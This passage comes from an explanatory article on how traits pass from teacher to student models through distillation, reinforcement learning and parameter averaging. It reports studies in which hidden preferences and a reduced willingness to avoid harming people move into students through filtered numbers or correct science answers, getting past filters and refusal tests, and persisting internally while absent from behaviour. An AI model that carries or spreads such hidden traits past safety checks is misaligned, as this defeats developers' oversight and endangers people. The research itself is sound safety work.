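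The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces, and when its preference came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. It was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5-7B only preferences for some animals transferred. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues consider favourite animals and trees simplistic traits and call for research on more complex ones.

Training on numbers doesn't produce the preference by itself. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained control students on numbers that the same model wrote under a neutral prompt. Those students' internal activity barely moved in the direction associated with the trait.

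### Why the starting model matters

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait passed only if the teacher and student started from the same model or from models that behaved very similarly. Their theorem helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step that lowers some loss L, such as a penalty for not naming owls. If a student with the same starting parameters then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step cannot raise L.

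The reason is short. A small change Δ in a model's parameters changes its outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the teacher moved by Δ_T, its outputs differ from the student's by JΔ_T. Gradient descent on the squared difference, with learning rate η, then moves the student by Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, and the overlap between the two moves is

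Δ_T · Δ_S = η|JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

J depends on the inputs, but a square is never negative whatever J is, so the student never moves against the teacher. Δ_T is the direction that lowers L fastest, so the student's move also lowers L or leaves it unchanged.

A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this works. Both start at 0. The model's number output is a + b, and b alone determines its preference for owls. The teacher's b is raised by 0.1, so its number output also rises by 0.1. That output doesn't show which parameter changed, so when a student trains on it, gradient descent raises both a and b to 0.05, and the student ends up with half of the teacher's preference for owls. A student from a different family has a number output of a − b. Training it to match the same teacher raises a to 0.05 and lowers b to −0.05, so its preference for owls decreases.

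The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, which could be zero. It also covers only one small training step, while real students take many.

### What carries the trait

Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that anything that makes "owl" more probable also makes certain numbers more probable. Schrodi and colleagues then found that traits still transferred when students trained only on tokens that were not entangled. They traced the effect to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. When they excluded those positions from training, the trait largely stopped transferring.

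Blank and colleagues studied how such small differences change the student. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. They calculated one by subtracting the model's average activations under a neutral prompt from its average activations under a prompt such as the owl prompt. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, almost nothing transferred to the student, even though the prompt was still there. The trait transferred when they added the vector without the prompt. Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector of its own, which accounted for over half of its new behaviour.

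This account also predicts which traits transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly never made the model name the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either. The account may also explain why teacher and student need to share a starting model. Qwen's vector improved its predictions of the numbers it had written with the trait, but the corresponding vector in another model, OLMo, made OLMo's predictions of those numbers worse.

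### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and learns a correction to each matrix W of them, which (apart from a scaling factor) is the product of two thin matrices:

new W = W + BA

The rank is the number of columns in B. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust 16 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction has only 64,000.

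Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. Their Qwen model named wolves in 8.9 per cent of answers before training. After it was trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the rate was 1.2 per cent at rank 1, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

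The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. At rank 8, students trained and tested under a prompt that called the model ChatGPT named wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers, but in only 0.9 per cent when tested under Qwen's usual prompt. In students trained with the usual prompt, Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt.

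Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the peak at middle ranks. Low ranks need higher learning rates, so they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. Transfer was then strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, students named cats 87 per cent of the time at rank 1 and 3 per cent after full fine-tuning. (They report the learning rate that gave the strongest trait among students that still wrote coherently, so these figures show how far transfer can go, not what a typical developer would get.)

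They argue that the cause is regularisation in general, meaning anything that restricts how freely a model can fit its training data. Penalising large changes produced strong transfer at high ranks, where there had been almost none. Adding new examples did too, though full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than LoRA at rank 2. This fits the steering-vector account. A student with plenty of freedom can fit a small set of number sequences one by one, but a restricted student, or one with far too many sequences to fit separately, does better to learn the single shift behind them all. Feng and colleagues offer a version of this as a hypothesis, and suspect that more complex traits might need less regularisation.

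The experiments in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) support the same conclusion. They used 100,000 number sequences and Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text. The average gain in the log-probability of the trait's answer fell only from 3.87 at rank 8 (about 48 times as likely) to 3.42 at rank 256 (about 31 times as likely). After full fine-tuning, students of a teacher with a preference for cats also generated cats more often than the original model did.

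Full fine-tuning on a small dataset of numbers usually doesn't transmit the teacher's traits. But commercial distillation rarely uses small datasets (the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were trained on 800,000 samples), so full fine-tuning is not a dependable safeguard.

### Ordinary text, and text that the teacher only selects

Draganov and colleagues introduced phantom transfer, which uses answers to everyday instructions, a more usual kind of training data than numbers. A teacher with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom, writes the answers, and a language model that knows the target deletes every answer in which it detects even a subtle sign of the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, even if they start from a different model than the teacher. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found faint traces of the preference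 in those answers, which human readers and language models can often spot. The traces would mean the same thing to any model, which may explain why the preference can pass between model families.

A teacher can pass on a trait by selecting data it didn't write. Aden-Ali and colleagues started with an existing collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They measured how much a system prompt such as "you love owls" changed how strongly a teacher favoured the preferred answer over the rejected one. If the teacher is twice as likely to give the preferred answer as the rejected one without the system prompt, and three times as likely with it, the pair scores log 3 − log 2, or 0.41. Students trained on the highest-scoring pairs acquired the trait. Many filters use a model to choose training data, so they could pass on that model's preferences through selection alone.

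### Correct answers from teachers that accept harm

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) studied a trait with higher stakes than a liking for owls, using versions of Qwen3-32B that differed in their willingness to accept harm to people. In each test scenario, the model managed an operation and could meet its goal only by risking injury to someone. The harm-accepting teacher avoided the harm in 24.9 per cent of scenarios, compared with 50.6 per cent for the original model and 56.3 per cent for the harm-avoiding teacher. All three had almost the same scores on knowledge tests and refused harmful requests about equally often.

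All three teachers answered the same science and reasoning questions, none of which involved harmful requests. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three could answer correctly, and trained students on one correct answer to each. The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, so two of the three came from other companies' model families.

The students got better at the subject matter and also became more like their teachers in how often they avoided harm. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7 per cent of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31.0 per cent after learning from the harm-accepting one, a gap of 27.7 percentage points. The gap for Granite was 23.5 points. The teachers were 31.4 points apart, so most of the difference between them passed to their students through answers to science questions.

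Students of the harm-avoiding teacher were also more reluctant to act when only property was at risk, so their caution was partly indiscriminate. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests showed no consistent difference between the students, and a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the change.

To find out what carried it, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, which made up about 2 per cent of each teacher's text. Most were ordinary words. "How" was a divergence token in 35 per cent of the places where the harm-accepting teacher used it, and never in the harm-avoiding teacher's answers. They then retrained the students without any penalty at those positions, and compared this with leaving out the same number of other positions at random:

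| Student | Positions left out | Harm avoidance, harm-avoiding teacher | Harm avoidance, harm-accepting teacher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 |
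| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 |

Leaving out the divergence tokens removed 59 per cent of Granite's gap and 29 per cent of Qwen's, with no significant loss of accuracy. The remedy is awkward, though, because a developer can find these tokens only by comparing the teacher with another version of it that has a different attitude. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap shrank because the cautious student became less cautious, while the student that needed correcting changed almost not at all.

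Having another model paraphrase the answers didn't remove the difference either. With all three paraphrasing models, students of the harm-avoiding teacher were still the more cautious ones. The choice of paraphrasing model also affected how cautious students became. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 18.6 points more often than before training when Granite rewrote the original teacher's answers, and 14.5 points less often when Ministral rewrote them.

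Tang and Yen got weaker results when they repeated the main experiment with teachers based on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Ministral, from the same company, shifted in the expected directions but by less. Granite's students hardly differed from one another. The Mistral teachers were 26.8 points apart, not much less than the Qwen teachers, so the smaller gap probably doesn't fully explain the weaker results. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

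### Scores alone, and training afterwards

The attitude also passed through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. After training with reverse KL on 6,943 knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4 per cent of scenarios when its teacher was harm-accepting and 35.8 per cent when its teacher was harm-avoiding. For Granite the figures were 33.4 and 42.5 per cent. These gaps are about a third as large as before, although the two procedures differ in more than who wrote the text. Reverse KL is slow to teach a student something it almost never does, but here the signal presumably lay in small preferences among words the students already used.

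Tang and Yen then tried to train the attitude away. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The pairs came from a general safety dataset. The table shows how often each student avoided harm:

| Student | Teacher | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% |
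| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% |

After preference training, the harm-accepting teacher's students still avoided harm less often than the normal teacher's, by 12.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.0 for Granite. Granite nevertheless avoided harm far more often than it would have with a normal teacher and no further training, while Qwen did not reach that level. Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers cut harm avoidance below 8 per cent in all four students and made them comply with more harmful requests. Replacing some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's helped without a significant loss of accuracy, much as replacement worked better than deletion for Gemini's traits.

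### Ten generations of owls

All of these experiments stop after one student. Vo and colleagues continued to the tenth, which makes theirs the most direct test so far of whether an inherited trait persists. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 short examples that named the owl. Each copy was the first teacher in its lineage, and the only model in it trained on text about owls. Each teacher wrote 30,000 continuations of number sequences, and a filter kept those made up only of digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining continuations, using LoRA at rank 16, then wrote numbers to train the next fresh copy.

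Vo and colleagues asked each model to choose an animal in 20 differently worded prompts, three times each, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. The original model never mentioned one in 300 answers. They also measured the trait internally. The fine-tuned teachers' activations differed from the original model's in a roughly shared direction, v, so the measure was how far a later model had moved along it:

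score = v · (model's activations − original model's activations)

To keep the test fair, they scored each lineage along a direction calculated from the other two lineages' teachers. These are the averages over the three lineages, with the internal score taken from layer 24 of 28:

| Generation | Answers that mention an owl | Internal score, relative to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | 100% | 100% |
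| 1 | 55.6% | about 75% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 57.5% |

The share of answers naming owls fell by far the most at the first step, probably because only that step changed the training data, from sentences about owls to numbers. If every later step had kept the same 55.6 per cent of the previous rate, owls would have made up 0.3 per cent of answers by generation ten. Instead, each step kept about 86 per cent of the rate between generations one and five, and about 93 per cent between five and ten. The retention rate r is therefore not constant, and extrapolating from a single student would badly underestimate how long this trait lasts.

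The internal score flattened out more than the behaviour did, though it was still falling at generation ten. A curve fitted to the first seven students, in which the score falls by about 7 per cent each time the number of generations doubles, predicted the last three almost exactly. If that pattern continued, the score at generation 100 would still be 45 per cent of the teacher's. The behavioural rates are too noisy to extrapolate this way. A curve that levels off at 23 per cent fits them slightly better than one that falls to zero, but Vo and colleagues treat a permanent floor as only a possibility.

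### Present inside, absent in behaviour

All the students had trained under Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues replaced it with an empty one, the three generation-ten students didn't mention owls in any of their 180 answers. Yet their internal scores were positive on every prompt, at a little over a quarter of the teacher's level.

This is possible because activations affect behaviour only through the probabilities of tokens, which many other things also shape. If a model is about 400 times as likely to say "dolphin" as "owl", an internal shift that makes "owl" ten times as likely as before still leaves "dolphin" ahead by 40 to 1, and 60 answers could easily contain no "owl". The sampling method can also hide the change completely. Vo and colleagues used Qwen's standard settings, which draw only from the most probable tokens that together make up 80 per cent of the probability,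 so a token outside that group never appears in any number of answers.

To test whether the internal difference was related to owls, the researchers took the difference between each generation-ten student's activations and the original model's, enlarged it and added it to the original model. Under the empty prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9 per cent of its answers, while the students had not mentioned them at all. The same treatment had no effect when the difference came from a lineage whose first teacher had no trait. The students therefore still carried something that can produce the behaviour, although the test enlarged it well beyond its strength in the students under that prompt.

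A developer would struggle to use the internal score as a safety test. Calculating v requires the original teachers, and someone who had those would already know what to look for. Vo and colleagues tried a substitute that doesn't need the teachers, a general owl direction calculated from the original model, but by generation ten it no longer gave a clear reading in two of the three lineages. Another substitute gave positive readings, but so did a decoy unrelated to owls.

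### How far the result reaches

Two of the three lineages began with teachers chosen because a high share of their number sequences passed the filter. Vo and colleagues had trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. All eight named the owl every time, but their pass rates ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent because some kept writing words instead of numbers. In a fourth lineage, the teacher wrote mostly words, few of its answers passed the filter, and the trait did not reach the first student. A filter can thus stop a trait without detecting it, by leaving too little data to learn from.

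The experiment also covers only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and one small kind of LoRA correction. With larger corrections, the first students mentioned owls in 1.7 per cent of answers or none, but their teachers' data had also passed the filter much less often, so the cause is unclear. Each generation restarted from the same original model, so every student had the shared starting point that subliminal learning usually needs, but also had to learn to like owls anew. Many commercial lineages change the starting model between generations, which Vo and colleagues did not test.

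The training also didn't reward or punish a preference for owls, but the preference mostly declined, as one would expect when each new learner starts without it. Selection might remove a harmful trait sooner, but only if the test brings the trait out. For example, a developer who rejected every model that mentioned owls under an empty prompt would have accepted all three generation-ten students.

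## Game-playing agents that learn from reward or from others' experience

In the owl experiment, no reward favoured one animal over another. Reinforcement learning adds a reward, so a learner can use what another agent has learned while its own results determine what it does.

An agent is a model that takes actions. At each step it observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number and may be zero for long stretches. Its policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

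return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. A perfect learner finds the policy with the highest return, even if no teacher ever used it. Games suit reinforcement learning because their rules supply the reward with almost no extra work.

### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, was the first program to defeat a world champion at the board game Go. Early versions learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against themselves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only from self-play, without any human games.

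AlphaGo Zero still imitates, but its teacher is an improved version of itself. Its neural network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network. The moves it recommends are usually much stronger than the network's own. Training then brings the network's probabilities p closer to the search's probabilities π, and its estimate v closer to the actual result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

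loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty for large parameters

A better network makes the next search stronger, and so on.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture to predict moves in a collection of amateur games. They then tested the networks on professional games:

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
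| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The imitator was best at predicting the professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The self-play networks were also better at predicting who would win, though this comparison is less fair because the imitator's training put little weight on predicting winners.

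It is harder to tell whether starting from human games does lasting harm. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating human players. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. But AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed features, so the human games may not explain the gap. It had also beaten top professionals 60–0, so its early imitation clearly hadn't limited it to the level of the players it learned from.

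Go players have standard corner sequences, called joseki. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of them but didn't necessarily keep using them. After 10 hours of training, it most often played a weak corner sequence. At 47 hours, it most often played a joseki that is also common among professionals, and it later played a new variation of that joseki more often.

AlphaGo Zero's training is a kind of lineage, since each version learns from games that earlier versions played. Yet neither the weak move nor the standard joseki became fixed. In the drift model, a move that disappears from the data never returns. AlphaGo Zero avoids this by mixing random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search:

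P = 0.75p + 0.25 × noise

The search also gives each move a bonus proportional to P√N/(1 + n), where N is the number of simulations so far and n is the number that included the move. After 100 simulations, an untried move with P = 0.05 has a bonus of 0.5, while a move with P = 0.5 that the search has tried 40 times has a bonus of 0.12. The search therefore tries moves it has neglected, and if one of them does well, the next network learns to play it more often.

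Each new network could generate training games only after winning more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best network so far.

### Kickstarting: a teacher whose influence fades

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A teacher can save some of that work. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a term for matching a teacher to the usual reward objective:

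loss = reward loss + λH

H = −Σ π_T(a) log π_S(a)

Here π_T(a) and π_S(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to action a. The student chooses the actions, and H differs from forward KL only by an amount that the student can't change, so this is on-policy distillation with a reward added. The weight λ falls during training until the student learns from the reward alone.

Schmitt and colleagues used 30 tasks in simulated three-dimensional environments, such as finding a way through a maze. A score of 100 means human level on every task. The teacher was a small network that reached 39.7 after 10 billion frames of experience. The students were larger:

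| | Without a teacher | Kickstarted |
|---|---|---|
| Frames to reach a score of 30 | 0.99 billion | 0.13 billion |
| Frames to reach 40 | 3.26 billion | 1.39 billion |
| Frames to reach 50 | 8.14 billion | 5.31 billion |
| Score after 10 billion frames | 51.9 | 56.9 |

The kickstarted student finished 43 per cent above its teacher. Kickstarting reduced the training frames needed to reach a score of 30 by a factor of about seven, but only by a factor of about one and a half for a score of 50, where the student was already well past its teacher. These figures exclude the 10 billion frames used to train the teacher, so kickstarting makes most sense when a teacher already exists or can train several students.

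The results depended heavily on how quickly λ fell:

| Weight on matching the teacher | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |

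When the weight on imitating the teacher was held constant, students stayed close to their teacher's level and finished more than ten points below the same network trained without a teacher. This would be easy to miss early in training, because after a billion frames the students were still well ahead of that network.

A single decision shows why. Suppose that one action earns Δ more reward than the other, and that the teacher chooses it with probability q. The loss is then smallest when the student's probability p satisfies

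p − q = (Δ/λ)p(1 − p)

If Δ is 0.5 and the teacher takes the better action 20 per cent of the time, the student takes it 31 per cent of the time when λ is 1, 85 per cent when λ is 0.1, and 98 per cent when λ is 0.01. It always takes the better action only when λ is 0. If the two actions earn the same reward, Δ is 0 and the student matches its teacher exactly, however small λ is.

Kickstarting can also combine several teachers. When Schmitt and colleagues used a separate expert for each task, the student reached a score of 50 in 0.85 billion frames and finished at 73.8. A student that only imitated the experts, without reward, did clearly worse.

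One of these experts had trained on a game of laser tag with a single opponent, where it found rewards too rarely to learn anything. The student mastered the game anyway, apparently by applying what it had learned from the expert on a version with three opponents. The weight on the single-opponent expert quickly fell to zero. Schmitt and colleagues tuned these weights automatically by training several students in parallel. Students that were doing badly copied the parameters and settings of better ones, including the weights, with small random changes to the settings.

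Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, also reused earlier agents but concentrated on value-based students. These students estimate the return from each action and usually take the action with the highest estimate, whereas kickstarted students adjust their action probabilities directly. A value-based student can learn from an existing policy which actions the teacher prefers, but not how much return to expect from them.

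### Sharing experience instead of actions

Value-based agents can also learn from other agents' records. *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues, 2022) simulated groups of ten such agents, each playing its own copy of a game. Each agent stored records of its situation, its action, the reward and what happened next. After a game, it could send a random sample of its records to its neighbours.

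The recipients use the records to estimate which actions earn reward, rather than training to repeat the recorded actions. A record of a failure can therefore help them avoid the same mistake.

In the game, agents combine elements to make new ones, such as earth and water to make mud, and earn more the further they get along a chain of combinations. One task had two chains, but the best result required leaving both partway and combining their products. Another had ten chains, only one of which led to the best result. The table shows how often at least one agent in the group found the best solution:

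| Who shares records | Two chains to combine | Ten chains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 0% |
| Everyone with everyone | 0% | 0% |
| Neighbours in a ring | 20% | 10% |
| Neighbours, plus a few distant links | 30% | 10% |
| Pairs, with occasional visits between them | 65% or 75% | 60% |

(The paper gives both figures for the pairs.)

Fully connected groups never succeeded on either task. The pairs did significantly better than every other arrangement on the ten-chain task. On the two-chain task, they did significantly better than the fully connected groups, but not significantly better than agents that shared nothing. On a third, easier task with only one chain, groups succeeded with or without sharing.

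Full sharing gave each agent more varied records but could make the group less varied, because the agents all learned from much the same data. Suppose each agent working alone has a 10 per cent chance of getting past a tempting but inferior solution. If ten agents work separately, the chance that at least one gets past it is about 65 per cent. If they share so much that they all behave alike, that chance falls towards 10 per cent.

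Sharing experience can also lead a group to settle on a poor solution after it has found a better one. Nisioti and colleagues tested this with a game in which a nearby diamond draws agents towards a route worth 2 points, while the other route is worth 5. In a fully connected group of 20, agents discovered the better route early in training, but the group still converged on the worse one. Partly connected groups found the better route and kept to it.

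This probably happened because records of the easy route outnumbered those of the better one, so the agents learned mostly from them. The records were accurate, so false information can't explain it. Fully connected groups did well when they shared small batches after every game but badly when they shared large ones. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that large batches contain too many similar records.

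Groups did worse when agents mostly shared the records that had the highest priority in their own training than when they shared random samples. A record that is informative for the sender may not be for a recipient that has learned different things.

### Improvement over generations

In kickstarting, researchers or an automatic procedure control how strongly the student imitates. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024), agents instead learned from reward how much to imitate. Each new agent could see the best agent of the previous generation acting in the same environment, but its objective included no term for imitation. The chance of seeing its predecessor fell steadily from 1 to 0, so the new agent eventually had to act without it.

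In one version of the experiment, each generation started from random parameters, so it could learn from earlier generations only by watching them. In one task, agents had to discover a fixed sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each wrong guess. After a single round of learning from predecessors, agents outperformed an agent that had trained alone for the length of five generations and had settled too early on a mediocre policy. Agents that navigated a grid to find goals also did better over several generations than in one long run.

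Vo and colleagues' students also started afresh in each generation, and their inherited preference mostly faded. Cook and colleagues' agents improved because reward favoured those that kept what worked and added to it. The researchers also chose the best agent of each generation for the next generation to learn from, which provided a second selection signal.

In another version, the agents' parameters stayed fixed after an initial phase of training, and each new generation learned only by storing information in memory. During the initial phase, the agents practised with a demonstrator that knew the answer but sometimes made mistakes. On the digit task, agents later improved less over the generations if this demonstrator had been too accurate, which Cook and colleagues think was because they had come to rely on it and had not learned to explore. If the demonstrator had been too random, the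 agents had not learned to watch others at all.

On the navigation task, the best demonstrators were more accurate but still imperfect. Even so, agents' performance usually dipped slightly at the end, when their predecessor was mostly out of sight.

### Feedback in place of a teacher

A language model that always fails at a problem learns nothing from a reward that shows only whether its answer is right. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use feedback to let a model learn from such problems without a stronger teacher.

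Their method, SDPO, has four steps:

1. The model attempts a problem, such as writing a program.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message saying that line 73 divides by zero.
3. The same model processes its attempt again, this time with the feedback in view, and computes new probabilities for the tokens it wrote.
4. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the new ones.

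Each token's score compares these two probabilities, as in CriticOPD, except that here both come from the same model.

In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n". The scores were negative around the mistake and close to zero elsewhere. If the environment reports only whether an attempt succeeded, SDPO uses a successful attempt as feedback on the failed attempts at the same problem.

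Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train R1 and which gives every token in an attempt the same score. On programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 48.8 per cent with SDPO and 41.2 per cent with GRPO. On science questions and tool use, where the environment gave no detailed feedback, SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6 per cent. On biology, however, GRPO was about three points better after five hours of training with both models they tested.

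SDPO has no outside teacher whose flaws the model could inherit, but the model evaluates its own attempts. If the feedback has no bearing on a bad habit, the model will give the habit about the same probability with the feedback as without it, and the habit will get a score close to zero. The feedback can also come from another language model, and the learner may then inherit that model's errors of judgement.

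### Flaws that the reward does not measure

A simple model helps to show when reward removes an inherited flaw. Suppose the flaw appears in a share p of attempts and has its own log-odds for training to adjust. The average push on those log-odds is then proportional to

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the flaw − average reward without it)

If the flaw makes no difference to the reward, GRPO on average neither strengthens nor weakens it. In any one batch, the flaw may by chance appear in more successful attempts than failed ones, and GRPO will then reinforce it along with the steps that solved the problem. These accidents tend to cancel out over many batches, so the flaw's frequency drifts instead of steadily falling. If the flaw happens to go with higher reward, it becomes more common.

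A reward that does penalise the flaw removes it slowly once it is rare, because of the same factor p(1 − p) that slowed the correction of rare errors under reverse KL. In this model, cutting a flaw from 1 to 0.5 per cent of attempts takes about nine times as long as cutting it from 10 to 5 per cent.

AlphaGo Zero's reward is 1 for any win, so a player that wastes points but still wins by half a point gets the same reward as one that wins by 50. This is harmless if only winning matters. Similarly, a language model rewarded only for correct answers can get full reward for one that contains unnecessary rechecking or doubt about the date, and users may care about both.

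The evidence from language models mostly agrees. Models built from R1's students kept R1's recognisable grammar after further training that included reinforcement learning. Gemini's scores on safety tests were similar before and after its later training. But neither result isolates the effect of a reward that ignores the flaw.

Training on reward can also change habits that the reward doesn't measure. SDPO's answers were up to 11 times shorter than GRPO's, although neither method rewarded short answers. SDPO can penalize individual tokens, whereas GRPO gives an unnecessary sentence in a correct answer the same credit as the rest. A flaw may also lower the reward indirectly, as when rechecking leaves too few tokens to finish the answer. Because a model's behaviours share parameters, training on one can also improve or worsen another.

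A developer who knows about a flaw can change the reward to discourage it, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language.

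## Copying or merging parameters instead of outputs

The agents that shared records of their games still had to learn from each record. A neural network can skip that step by copying another network's parameters, which contain everything that network has learned. In the kickstarting experiments, for example, students that were doing badly copied the parameters of better ones. In a lineage of exact copies, the retention rate r is 1 for every skill and flaw.

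Developers can also average two models by taking the mean of each pair of corresponding parameters. Or they can calculate what one round of training changed,

τ = parameters after training − parameters before training

and add τ to a related model, which then gains some of the new behaviour without the training. A LoRA correction is a difference of this kind that developers keep in a separate file. Subtracting τ should undo the training, at least roughly.

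### Hinton's comparison with human teaching

People can't copy or merge their knowledge this way. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton points out that the same digital model can run on different pieces of hardware, "which makes the model immortal". A person's knowledge depends on the connections in one brain and dies with it. People therefore have to teach each other, which Hinton regards as a form of distillation. According to Jason vs the Noise's *Insight / signal* (2026), Hinton estimates that teaching conveys roughly 100 bits of information per sentence.

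In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton describes many copies of one model that each process different data. Each copy works out how it would change its parameters, and then every copy applies the average change. If the model has a trillion parameters, he says, the copies exchange about a trillion bits. At 100 bits per sentence, that is ten billion sentences, which would take a teacher about 1,600 years to say at one every five seconds.

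These figures measure how much is sent, which can be far more than the receiving model learns from it. A copy that has just processed one page of text still sends a trillion numbers, though the page might contain only a few thousand bits of new information. A student model can also get much more from its teacher than a human student can. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, but a student model that trains on the teacher's probabilities receives 100,000 numbers at every position.

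Still, Hinton is right that averaging combines what the copies have learned. If they all start from the same parameters and take one small training step on equal amounts of data, the average of their changes is the change a single model would make in one step on all the data. Averaging also spreads mistakes. If one copy in a thousand trains on faulty data, every copy takes on a thousandth of the resulting change.

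### Why averaging needs a common origin

Consider a tiny network with two parameters, a and b, and two internal units. It should return the size of a number without its sign, so that both 10 and −10 give 10. Its output is

max(0, ax) + max(0, bx)

The network is always right when a = 1 and b = −1, because the first unit handles positive numbers and the second handles negative ones. It is also always right when a = −1 and b = 1, with the two units' roles swapped.

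| Network | a | b | Output for 10 | Output for −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 12 | 9 |
| Model 2, same origin | 0.9 | −1.1 | 9 | 11 |
| Average of models 1 and 2 | 1.05 | −1 | 10.5 | 10 |
| Model 3, different origin | −1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Average of models 1 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0 |

Models 1 and 2 make different mistakes, and averaging their parameters produces a model better than either. Model 3 makes no mistakes, but averaging its parameters with model 1's produces a model that loses the abilities of both, because each unit combines two opposite functions that nearly cancel.

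Training doesn't determine which unit learns which function, so two networks that start from different random parameters will almost certainly arrange the functions differently. A layer of only ten units has 3.6 million possible orders. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually keep its arrangement, so their parameters still correspond. Subliminal learning also usually needs a shared starting model.

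Averaging also can't correct a mistake that both models make. If models 1 and 2 had both returned 12, their average would have returned 12 too. As with the chess players, averaging tends to cancel only scattered errors.

### Model soups and what followed

*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) showed that averaging models' parameters could improve large models. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, 72 times to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed in settings such as the learning rate. Developers would normally keep only the most accurate model.

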